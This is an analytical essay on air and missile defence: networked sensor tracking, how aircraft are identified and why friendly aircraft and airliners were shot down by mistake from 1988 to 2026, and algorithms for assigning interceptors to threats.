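The flight tests are more impressive. In July 2021, IBCS combined data from Army, Air Force and Marine Corps sensors to engage a stand-in for a cruise missile, according to the Department of Defense's *IAMD SAR 2021*. Portal Obronny's *Pierwsza operacyjna bateria Patriot z IBCS w US Army*, an article from a Polish defence news site, reports that a Patriot interceptor hit a similar target in November 2022 without a Patriot radar taking part. In October 2025, soldiers intercepted two manoeuvring cruise missiles, the Army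 told Sherman (2025) for *IBCS coordinates cruise missile intercepts in key follow-on operational test*. Northrop Grumman reported 34 successful flight tests in a row by July 2026, in a press release reproduced in WebWire's *Tested and Trusted*.

Those 34 tests aren't a random sample of real engagements, because the Army chooses the date, the place and the target, and usually fires at one or two targets at a time. If they were a random sample, a success rate below about 92 percent would be hard to reconcile with them. The tests prove that a launcher can hit a target using another unit's radar, but they provide much less evidence about whether the network can run for three days or keep a crowded air picture free of false tracks, the two things it struggled with most in 2016.

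IBCS is now in operational use on a small scale. Poland declared its first IBCS-equipped Patriot battalion, with two batteries, fully operational on 18 December 2025. The US Army sent its first set to a battalion in Texas in December 2024, mainly for testing. In October 2026, Eurasia Review's *Northrop Grumman Selected To Build New Variant* carried Northrop Grumman's statement that the system was fielded for US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. But no operational US Patriot battery qualified on it until 18 November 2026, when one in South Korea did, Portal Obronny reports. More batteries from the same battalion were due to follow within weeks.

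### How a shared track goes wrong

Duplicate tracks often begin with poor alignment. The radar that points a fifth of a degree off places its plots 350 metres away, well outside a 150-metre gate, so the software starts a second track for the same aircraft. The defenders may then waste an interceptor on the duplicate or overestimate the size of the raid. Widening the gate would remove the duplicate, but it could also merge two missiles flying close together into one track, and the defenders would fire at only one of them.

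Swapped identities are harder to notice. When a friendly fighter and a hostile missile cross paths, the software can attach each one's plots to the other's track. Both positions remain accurate and both symbols move normally, but the fighter now carries the hostile label. A new IFF check may reveal the mistake if there is time for one. A wrong label, whatever its cause, can lead a ship to fire on a friendly aircraft, as when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter in December 2024.

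When plots stop arriving, most trackers keep the symbol moving along its predicted path for a while. This bridges short gaps, such as when a missile passes behind a hill, but it also hides the loss of data from the operator. After ten seconds without a plot, a missile turning at 20 metres per second squared would be a kilometre from its symbol. A display can make the loss visible by showing the age of the last measurement and drawing the uncertainty as a growing circle.

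A launcher in a network needs a working connection to reach any radar, a weakness that a stand-alone battery with its own radar close by doesn't have. In the 2016 test, a broken relay put a launcher out of use. If a failure splits the network in two, each half keeps updating its own air picture, and the two pictures may have conflicting track numbers and labels when the halves reconnect.

A wrong track does the most damage when everyone shares it. If one misaligned radar distorts a CEC track shared by ten ships, all ten crews will see the same error, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. To check the track, a crew needs evidence that has not already gone into it, such as a camera image or a radio call to the pilot, and enough time to get that evidence before it has to decide.

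## Identifying a target, and what investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

A track shows where an object is and how it is moving, but not whose it is. Identifying the object requires other evidence, nearly all of it indirect.

### How a track gets its label

The most direct evidence of an aircraft's identity is a reply from its identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder. Replies come in several types, called modes. Air traffic controllers use Mode III, in which any aircraft can reply with a four-digit code that the controllers assign. Other modes are for military aircraft only. The most secure of these, Mode IV and its successor Mode 5, use encryption so that an enemy can't imitate the reply.

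A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft is also silent if its transponder has lost power or has the wrong code loaded. Suppose 200 friendly aircraft and one hostile one are in the air, and 95 percent of the friendly ones reply. Ten friendly aircraft are silent along with the hostile one, so only one of the eleven silent aircraft is hostile.

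A civil transponder code proves little about whether an aircraft is civilian or military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) records that Iranian military aircraft in the Persian Gulf had replied in civil as well as military modes, and sometimes flew along commercial routes. Some Iranian fighters that threatened US ships in April 1988 sent no reply.

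Speed often doesn't distinguish an airliner from a fighter. According to the same investigation, an Airbus normally climbed at 650 to 690 kilometres an hour, and Iranian F-14 fighters had patrolled at 650 to 740. Height is more useful. The investigators thought a ship was unlikely to treat an aircraft above 7,600 metres as a threat. But an airliner that has just taken off is much lower, at heights where an attacker might also fly.

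Defenders also check whether an aircraft is following a flight corridor. Airliners follow published airways, and military planners assign their own aircraft return routes, heights and times. An aircraft that follows the plan is probably friendly, but the crew on the ground or ship can only judge this if they know the plan. In the Gulf, 18 commercial airways covered at least half of the navigable water, so an attacker could easily have been inside one. Where an aircraft took off can be just as ambiguous, because some airfields serve both airliners and fighters.

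Crews can also listen for the aircraft's own radar, whose signal may reveal its type, or call the pilot by radio. But a fighter can fly with its radar off, and a pilot who doesn't answer may be listening to another frequency. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the 1988 investigation, considered a visual check the only positive way to tell a friendly or commercial aircraft from a hostile one. That usually requires another aircraft close enough for its crew to see the target.

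These signs often conflict or are missing, so the rules also need a default label. A track coming from a hostile coast may start as "unknown, assumed enemy", and the crew then needs evidence to clear it, whereas they would need evidence to declare a plain "unknown" hostile. If no more evidence arrives before the deadline, the default can decide whether the crew fires.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

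Even an accurate identification method produces mostly false alarms when hostile objects are rare enough. They were very rare in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks on areas that Patriot was defending, amid about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft over 30 days. (A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.)

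Suppose that the defenders recognise all nine missiles and misread only one sortie in a thousand as hostile. They get 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so 41 of the 50 alarms are false. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in terms of odds:

Odds after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm for a missile ÷ chance of an alarm for an aircraft)

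Before the alarm, the odds that an object is a missile rather than an aircraft are 9 to 41,000. A missile always sets off the alarm and an aircraft sets it off one time in a thousand, so an alarm multiplies the odds by 1,000, to 9,000 to 41,000, or 9 to 41. About four out of five alarms are therefore false, even though the method is right about 99.9 percent of aircraft.

| Friendly sorties misread as hostile | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
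|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

Patriot's actual record in Iraq falls between the last two rows. US units carried out eleven engagements, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). The two engagements of friendly aircraft were 18 percent of the total, but only about one for every 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties. The error rate per observation was lower still, because several batteries could detect the same aircraft at different times. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible observations in the millions.

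A crew can't decide whether to fire from these odds alone. In the example, firing at all 50 alarms would shoot down 41 friendly aircraft, while ignoring them all would let nine missiles through. Firing would do less harm if a missile that got through did more than about 4.6 times as much harm as the loss of an aircraft, and in 2003 commanders feared chemical warheads.

A further check is usually better than either course. A check that takes ten seconds, clears nine in ten aircraft and never clears a missile would cut the false alarms from 41 to about four. But it has to use different evidence from the first check. If the 41 aircraft set off the alarm because their transponders had failed, a second IFF query would clear none of them.

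The odds that an alarm is real also change from minute to minute. If a satellite has just detected a launch, an alarm where the missile would be expected is much more likely to be real than one on a quiet night when dozens of aircraft are flying home.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus was on a scheduled flight to Dubai and had left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used.

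The ship's Aegis radar detected the airliner 87 kilometres away, and the decision to fire came about seven minutes later. The captain, Will Rogers, knew of a possible threat for the last three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within about 19 kilometres. Rogers turned the firing key himself, so a human was in the loop. The public version of the U.S. Department of Defense report omits the combat system's automatic settings.

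The data in that system were correct. They showed an aircraft climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit it at about 4,100 metres, and sending only a civil IFF code. It was inside its 37-kilometre-wide airway, about 6 kilometres from the centre line. But Rogers's crew told him that it was an F-14, and later that it was descending and speeding up.

The F-14 label probably began with a quirk of the IFF equipment. One operator had a separate readout that collected replies from a chosen patch of sky. Selecting a track set the position of the patch, but the patch didn't move with the track. The operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while it flew more than 10 kilometres. The readout was therefore still collecting replies from around the airfield, and it picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.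 Investigators thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day was carrying radio signals unusually far.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show height, which appeared only as a number on small displays at individual consoles. To know whether an aircraft was climbing, a crew member had to compare readings over time. Around the last minute, a petty officer began calling out that the airliner was descending. He may have mistaken its distance, which was falling, for its height. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously bend new evidence to fit what they expect. Another operator remembered seeing a height of 7,800 feet (2,400 metres). The airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

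Rogers's main adviser on air threats had the aircraft's correct height on a display in front of him, but he passed on the petty officer's report without looking. He told investigators he'd had no reason to doubt his colleagues. An officer had earlier called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the frigate USS Sides, about 33 kilometres away, crew members recalled identifying the aircraft as a scheduled flight, and the captain judged it was no threat. His position was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

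The crew's recent experience also gave them reason to expect a fighter. In the month before, US ships in the area had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Meanwhile, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in one week. Neither figure gives the true odds that an aircraft was a fighter, because ships challenged only aircraft that already seemed suspicious, but they show that warship crews and air traffic controllers could have very different impressions of the same airspace.

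Radio warnings didn't resolve the doubt about the aircraft's identity. The airliner could not receive warnings on the military distress frequency, and its pilots, who were busy climbing and talking to controllers, were probably not monitoring the civil one. Most of the warnings gave a course and speed instead of the aircraft's IFF code, so a pilot who heard one might not have known which aircraft it was for. Fogarty recommended including the code.

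Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information and time he had, and that nobody in the US Navy was culpable. He also found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, disagreed. He argued that without the mistakes, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship and not answering.

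Crowe's argument shows how much the default label mattered, but it probably understates the effect of the errors. Rogers had told his superiors that he intended to fire when the aircraft was about 37 kilometres away, but then chose to wait, partly because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. An accurate report that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil code would have given him two more reasons to keep waiting.

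### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Unlike the computer on the Vincennes, which was right when the crew was wrong, the Patriot system in Iraq misidentified its target. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* records that, shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself.

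FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which here meant that it was working without its normal links to other units, not that it was choosing its own targets. Parts of its communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, according to another FlightGlobal report. The crew decided to fire. US Central Command found that it had done so in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a Pentagon news story.

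The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the time from classification to destruction as three minutes. It also says that an aircraft could pass for a missile because the software's criteria were very broad, as they had to cover missiles from all over the world. The crew sent an IFF question, but the Tornado didn't answer, which appeared to confirm the wrong classification. British investigators suspected that its transponder had lost power, although the equipment had seemed normal to the men on board.

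US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause, and the British investigators also criticised Patriot's classification criteria, the rules of engagement and the crew's training. The failed transponder explains why the Tornado wasn't identified as friendly, but not why the software classified it as a missile.

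After the Tornado was lost, commanders put people more firmly in control of Patriot's firing. But in early April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, and none of the several people who could have objected did so. Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all believed the aircraft was a missile, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

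The wrong label also made the crews think they had less time than they did. A short-range ballistic missile has to be engaged within minutes, but there is no such deadline for a friendly fighter returning home.

The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified some wider faults. Mode IV IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The links between air defence systems were so weak that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley, an Army researcher, adds that earlier tests had revealed misclassification problems, but operator training had not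 included information about them.

The panel recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training. The loss of the F/A-18 does not necessarily count against this recommendation. Operators already had more control by then, but the Army could not have provided the rest in the days between the two shootdowns.

### Ukraine International Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation, but had not closed its airspace to airliners.

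Iran's accident investigators traced the mistake to a mobile missile launcher whose crew had moved it and not realigned it properly, leaving its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore seemed to be approaching from a direction where no departing flight should have been. The radar was detecting a real aircraft at the right distance, but the wrong bearing made it impossible to match the aircraft to an airway or an airport.

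The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message didn't get through. According to the Iranian account, he fired about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and launched a second missile half a minute later. The procedures required him to get permission from someone at a higher level before firing, but nothing physically prevented him from firing without it.

Iran's investigators blamed human error by the launcher's crew. A Canadian government forensic team, which had no access to the launcher or to witnesses in Iran, reported in 2021 that it had found no evidence the attack was premeditated. It held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible for allowing flights during the alert and for poor command and control of the missile unit. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and outsiders have not been able to verify the alignment error.

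The operator had only 45 seconds, but a phone line to air traffic control would have helped more than extra time. Because the launcher was misaligned, the operator could have watched the symbol for another minute and still misjudged the aircraft's position.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The US Navy's investigation into the cruiser Gettysburg dealt most directly with the time available for human judgement. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the ship was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. When the carrier's aircraft returned, the Gettysburg mistook two F/A-18F fighters for cruise missiles and fired at both.

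The first missile destroyed one fighter after its crew had ejected. The second passed about 30 metres from the other aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The ship also targeted a third fighter but didn't fire at it. Here too a person, the ship's captain, decided to engage.

The air picture had been deteriorating for hours. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that Link 16, which the carrier group used to share positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment also had intermittent faults. Some replies were out of date, and others did not match tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the watch team didn't know that IFF was faulty. A track that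 sent no IFF reply therefore looked more suspicious to them than it should have.

Other sources of information failed at about the same time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had a fault. The watch was changing, and crew members believed that all the friendly aircraft were already back on the carrier, so the fighters appeared on the display as unknown. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the crew in its combat information centre did not know when the aircraft would return or by what route. With an accurate return plan, they would have known to expect friendly aircraft even with IFF and Link 16 out of action.

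The Gettysburg had little practice working with the carrier group. It had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A joint exercise held before the deployment was planned to last ten days but lasted two.

The investigators nevertheless concluded that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required" to prevent the shootdown, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and said action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025.

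Events after the first launch support the investigators' view that poor communication mattered as much as speed. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement to order the ship to cease fire, Marine Corps Times reports. Both missiles had left the ship within about a minute or two, so only an immediate order could have stopped the second. But the delay could have endangered other aircraft if the ship had continued firing.

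Accounts of the cause give different weight to equipment. The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, a lack of cohesion and too little "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not challenge the captain strongly enough, but it doesn't mention IFF. The full investigation lists the faults in IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind the finding against the captain. A naval officer told TWZ and other reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis. Even with enough information to avoid a mistake, the crew would have had to know which parts of the display to distrust, and to ask the carrier.

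Fogarty had called Rogers's decision prudent in 1988, although the aircraft's correct height was on a screen beside Rogers. Investigators judged the Gettysburg's captain more harshly, even though he had worse equipment. They considered everything he could have known, including the condition of his own ship's systems, whereas Fogarty judged Rogers mainly on what his crew had told him.

### Kuwait and Hormuz, 2026

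Two incidents in the current war with Iran can't yet support any conclusion about automation. In one, three US F-15E fighters were shot down by mistake over Kuwait in March 2026. The Associated Press (2026) attributes the shootdown to Kuwaiti air defences, but other accounts attribute it to a fighter pilot. If ground defences fired, investigators would need to examine the IFF equipment, the data links between the US and Kuwait, and the mode in which the battery was operating. If a pilot fired, they would need to know what the pilot saw and what a controller had told them.

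On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. Two days later Central Command gave the cause as "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*. It said that Iranian drones and missiles had been threatening ships and American forces in the area. The finding is preliminary, and the full investigation continues. Central Command has not said how the other aircraft identified its target, how long its crew had or what data they used. Nothing published so far implicates a ground-based or ship-based air defence system.

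### Too little time, a wrong picture or too much trust

Lack of time only partly explains these shootdowns. The Vincennes crew had seven minutes, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about three, and investigators found that the Gettysburg's crew and the rest of its group had long enough. Only the launcher crew in Tehran fired within a minute of detection. In each case, the urgency came from misidentifying the aircraft. An airliner or a returning fighter was not about to hit anyone, but the crews could not know that at the time, and the pressure on them was real. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the identification.

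Some of the tests would have taken seconds. Rogers's adviser needed to look at a number twice, and the Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier whether all its aircraft had landed. Others were difficult or impossible. The Patriot battery lacked its normal communications and had few people to ask, and the operator in Tehran could not reach the one centre that might have corrected him.

Each of these shootdowns involved a wrong picture of the target, but the error arose at a different point each time. Patriot's software misclassified its targets. On the Vincennes, the crew had correct data but relied on a mistaken account of it. A misaligned launcher made Flight 752 appear in the wrong place, and the Gettysburg lost several sources of identification in one evening. More accurate radar might have prevented Patriot's mistakes, but not the others.

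Trust made each error harder to catch, whether crews trusted a machine or their colleagues. The Patriot cases are the clearest examples of trust in a machine, since the Army had taught crews to rely on the software. The officers on the Vincennes trusted their colleagues over their instruments, and would have done better to trust the computer. The Gettysburg's crew trusted that IFF was working. Telling crews to be more sceptical of automation would have helped in Iraq but might have done harm on the Vincennes.

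Investigations like these can't show how often a given check prevents a shootdown, because nobody investigates when a crew looks again and lets an airliner pass. They also provide little evidence about the opposite mistake, failing to fire at a real attacker. Rogers was well aware of that danger. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the same waters, killing 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire at it.

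## Assigning interceptors to threats

When several threats appear at once, the defenders have to decide which to engage first and how many interceptors to fire at each. Designers usually divide this work into two steps. Threat evaluation scores each threat by how dangerous it is, and weapon-target assignment uses those scores to allocate the interceptors.

### Ranking the threats

*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) sets out a design for software that scores every aircraft against every defended place in real time. The assignment software uses these scores to propose engagements to the operators.

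A simple way to score a threat is to multiply the value of its target by the chance that the threat will destroy it if nobody intervenes. A missile with an 80 percent chance of destroying a power station rated 10 scores 8. If there is a 30 percent chance that the missile is instead heading for a depot rated 5, which it would be equally likely to destroy, the score falls to 6.8.

Urgency is harder to combine with value. Suppose a launcher can fire once every 15 seconds. It has 10 seconds to fire at a drone heading for a warehouse and 40 seconds to fire at a missile heading for a hospital. Firing at the drone first leaves time for both. If the software ranks threats by value alone, it fires at the missile first and is too late for the drone. But if the launcher has only one interceptor left, it should fire it at the missile. Urgency is a good guide to the order of firing, and value is a good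 guide to which threat to leave unopposed when there aren't enough interceptors.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (Palmas, 2025) reports that real systems commonly use simple rules, such as engaging the closest drone first or giving priority to drones near the most valuable places. These rules are fast and easy to understand, but engaging the closest drone first uses interceptors on whatever arrives first, even if it is a decoy.

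More elaborate rankings also account for uncertainty. Pandey and Muniraj (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, simulated a team of drones defending a zone against a swarm. Their software ranks each attacker by its time to reach the zone, the risk it poses, its links to the rest of the swarm and the uncertainty of its track. It also limits how often a defender switches targets, because each switch wastes flying time. The defenders stopped 85.6 percent of the attackers with imperfect sensors and 99.9 percent with perfect ones, so nearly all the failures came from the sensing, not the ranking.

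### The assignment formula

The static weapon-target assignment problem is to choose the assignment that minimises the expected loss:

Expected loss = sum over all threats of [value × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …]

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the hit chances of the weapons assigned to that threat. The formula multiplies the chances of missing because a threat gets through only if every weapon misses it. This assumes the misses are independent, which they aren't if all the interceptors are following the same bad track. Each interceptor can go to only one threat. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to a 1958 paper by Alan Manne. The approach works for launchers on land, at sea or in orbit. "Static" means all the weapons fire at once, whereas dynamic versions, such as the one in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026), revise the assignment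 after each shot.

Suppose three missiles are approaching an airbase, a hospital and a warehouse, and commanders have rated them 10, 6 and 3. The defenders have four identical interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting the missile it is fired at.

A greedy rule assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the missile where it will reduce the expected loss most. The first goes to the airbase missile and cuts the expected loss there from 10 to 3, a gain of 7. The second goes to the hospital missile, for a gain of 4.2. A second shot at the airbase missile and a first shot at the warehouse missile would then each gain 2.1, so one of the last two interceptors goes to each.

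| Interceptors against the airbase, hospital and warehouse missiles | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1 | 0.9 + 1.8 + 0.9 = 3.6 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 0.9 + 0.54 + 3 = 4.44 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.08 + 6 + 3 = 9.08 |

No assignment does better than 3.6. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, prove that the greedy rule is optimal when each extra interceptor against the same threat adds less benefit than the one before, as it does here.

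Now suppose two batteries have two interceptors each and don't share their plans. Each applies the greedy rule and fires at the airbase and hospital missiles. Nobody fires at the warehouse missile, and the expected loss is 4.44. This can happen even if both batteries have a perfect air picture, because neither knows what the other will do. If one battery announces its two targets in a single message, the other can see that its best remaining shots are at the airbase and warehouse missiles, which brings the expected loss back to 3.6.

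*The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018) studies the general case, in which units choose in turn. If each unit knows all the earlier choices, the greedy rule achieves at least half the value of the best plan. The guarantee falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest group of units that choose independently. In one example with four units and five targets, the best plan scores 9. The greedy rule scores 8 with full information and 6 when some units can't see some of the earlier choices. If communication is limited, they find it best to divide the units into equal groups whose members share everything with each other.

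A guarantee that the greedy rule will prevent at least half as much loss as the best plan would not reassure many commanders. In the example, the best plan prevents 15.4 of a possible loss of 19, and preventing only half as much would leave an expected loss of 11.3. The greedy rule usually does much better than that, but it can perform badly when the interceptors differ. Suppose missiles worth 10 and 8 are approaching. A long-range interceptor can hit either with a chance of 0.9, while a short-range one can reach only the missile worth 10, with a chance of 0.8. The greedy rule assigns the long-range interceptor to the missile worth 10. The short-range interceptor can only be assigned to the same missile, so the other is not engaged and the expected loss is 8.2. Assigning the long-range interceptor to the missile worth 8 would have reduced the expected loss to 2.8.

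### What the 1986 proof means for a real attack

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that weapon-target assignment is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a proposed plan keeps the loss below a given limit, but no known method always finds such a plan quickly. Proofs of this kind show that any case of some known hard problem can be rewritten as an assignment problem, so a fast method for assignment would solve the other problem quickly too. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

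A small example shows why the problem is hard. Suppose two missiles are each worth 10, and five interceptors have hit chances of 57, 52, 47, 41 and 34 percent against either. The best plan makes the two missiles' chances of getting through as equal as possible. Because multiplying chances corresponds to adding their logarithms, this amounts to dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is an NP-complete problem. Five interceptors can be divided in only 16 ways, but each extra interceptor doubles that number, and fifty can be divided in more than 500 trillion ways.

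*Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), a Bell Labs design for the American missile defence programme of the time, used approximate methods because the problem had been proved NP-complete. In other early work, Hosein and Athans concluded from the proof that finding the best answer essentially required checking every possibility. With fifteen interceptors and forty missiles, there are about 10²⁴ possible assignments, and a computer checking a billion a second would need 34 million years to get through them.

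If computer scientists are right, the proof rules out only a method that is fast in every case. Most cases may still be easy, and some whole classes of them are. The greedy rule solves the problem when the interceptors are identical. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) shows that the formula becomes a simple sum if each threat gets exactly one shot. Standard methods can then find the best plan quickly.

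The proof also applies only to finding the best plan, and a slightly worse one is often much easier to find. With the five unequal interceptors, the best plan pairs the 57 and 52 percent interceptors and leaves an expected loss of 4.13. The greedy rule pairs the 57 percent interceptor with the 41 percent one and leaves an expected loss of 4.22, only 2 percent more.

Exact solvers have improved greatly. Before *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues, 2007), they could not solve even 20 weapons against 20 targets. Ahuja and colleagues solved cases with 80 of each exactly, and found almost optimal plans for 200 of each within a few seconds. In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) report that their solver handles 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets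 on a laptop, and that it takes seconds to find exact solutions to problems that used to take hours. Iran's April 2024 attack on Israel involved far fewer targets, a few hundred drones and missiles.

The method treats each group of weapons that could be assigned to a target as a single option. There are too many options to list, so the solver starts with a few and allows fractions of an option, which makes the problem much easier. It then adds options that would reduce the loss and solves again, until no more options help. The loss in this fractional answer is a lower limit for any plan made of whole options. The solver then adds constraints to rule out fractions and splits the problem into cases until it finds a whole-option plan that matches the limit, which proves that the plan is the best without checking all the others.

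Realistic constraints can increase solving time more than the size of the problem does. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, simulated two launchers defending against six missiles, and ruled out pairs of shots in which the interceptors might collide or one might home in on the other. These constraints increased the solver's running time from 0.1 seconds to three hours. It found its answer in less than 100 seconds and spent the rest of the time proving that no better one existed. A crew doesn't need the proof, but even 100 seconds is longer than the windows of 51 and 7 seconds calculated earlier for cruise missiles.

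Errors in the inputs may also increase losses more than an imperfect solver does. If the hit chance in the first example is really 0.5 instead of 0.7, the 2, 1, 1 assignment is still the best available, but its expected loss rises from 3.6 to 7.0. The two uncoordinated batteries would also have an expected loss of 7.0, so coordination would gain nothing.

### Distributed, learned and language-model methods

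| Method | Speed | Guarantee | What an operator can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | Well under a second | Optimal for identical interceptors, otherwise at least half the best value | The gain behind each choice |
| Exact solver | From a fraction of a second to hours | The best plan for the given inputs, if it finishes | The plan and how far it could be from the best |
| Distributed bidding | One to three rounds of messages in tests | No change to a single interceptor would improve the plan | The gain behind each accepted bid |
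| Reinforcement learning | A fraction of a second, after long training | None | The choice, but not the reason for it |
| Language model | 1 to 2 seconds per query in a 2025 test | None | A written reason, which may be wrong |

Distributed methods let batteries coordinate without a central computer. In Mammadov and colleagues' method, each battery lists every change to the assignment of one of its own interceptors that would reduce the total loss, and sends the list to the others. All the batteries merge the lists, accept the change that reduces the loss most, and delete any other change that involves the same interceptor or target. They repeat this until the merged list is empty, then begin a new round. Mammadov and colleagues prove that the reductions in loss from changes accepted in the same round add up, so a battery can work out its list without knowing what weapons the others have.

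In the airbase, hospital and warehouse example, this method assigns one interceptor to each missile in the first round and the fourth interceptor to the airbase missile in the second, giving a loss of 3.6. It can also undo mistakes. In the example with long-range and short-range interceptors, it starts with the greedy rule's poor choice but switches the long-range interceptor in the third round, which cuts the loss to 2.8. In the example with five unequal interceptors, it stops at a loss of 4.22 because improving the plan would require reassigning several at once.

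Mammadov and colleagues tested their method on 100 small random cases, with two to five targets and up to nine weapons. After one or two rounds, the median loss was nearly identical to the optimum. In larger cases, with up to 30 targets and 15 units, the method beat two older distributed ones, although one of those allows only one weapon per target, which Mammadov and colleagues acknowledge is a handicap. Their method is meant for poor communications, but in each round every unit has to wait for the lists from all the others. One broken link could therefore delay the whole defence unless the designers add a time limit.

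Reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. Palmas simulated 50 drones attacking three zones, with values of 2, 5 and 10, defended by four aimed weapons. The network trained for 80 million simulated steps, with a penalty whenever a drone hit a zone. Over 500 test attacks, damage averaged 40.7 percent of the maximum, compared with 52.1 percent for a hand-written rule based on distance, explosive power and the value of the zones. The improvement is substantial, but Palmas didn't test the network against an exact solver or a rule that calculates the gain from each shot.

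Palmas intends the network to make recommendations that a person approves or changes. In the simulation, though, the drones start about 100 metres from the nearest zone, and the fastest fly at 30 metres a second, so the first could arrive in under four seconds. Nobody could review separate recommendations for four weapons and fifty drones in that time.

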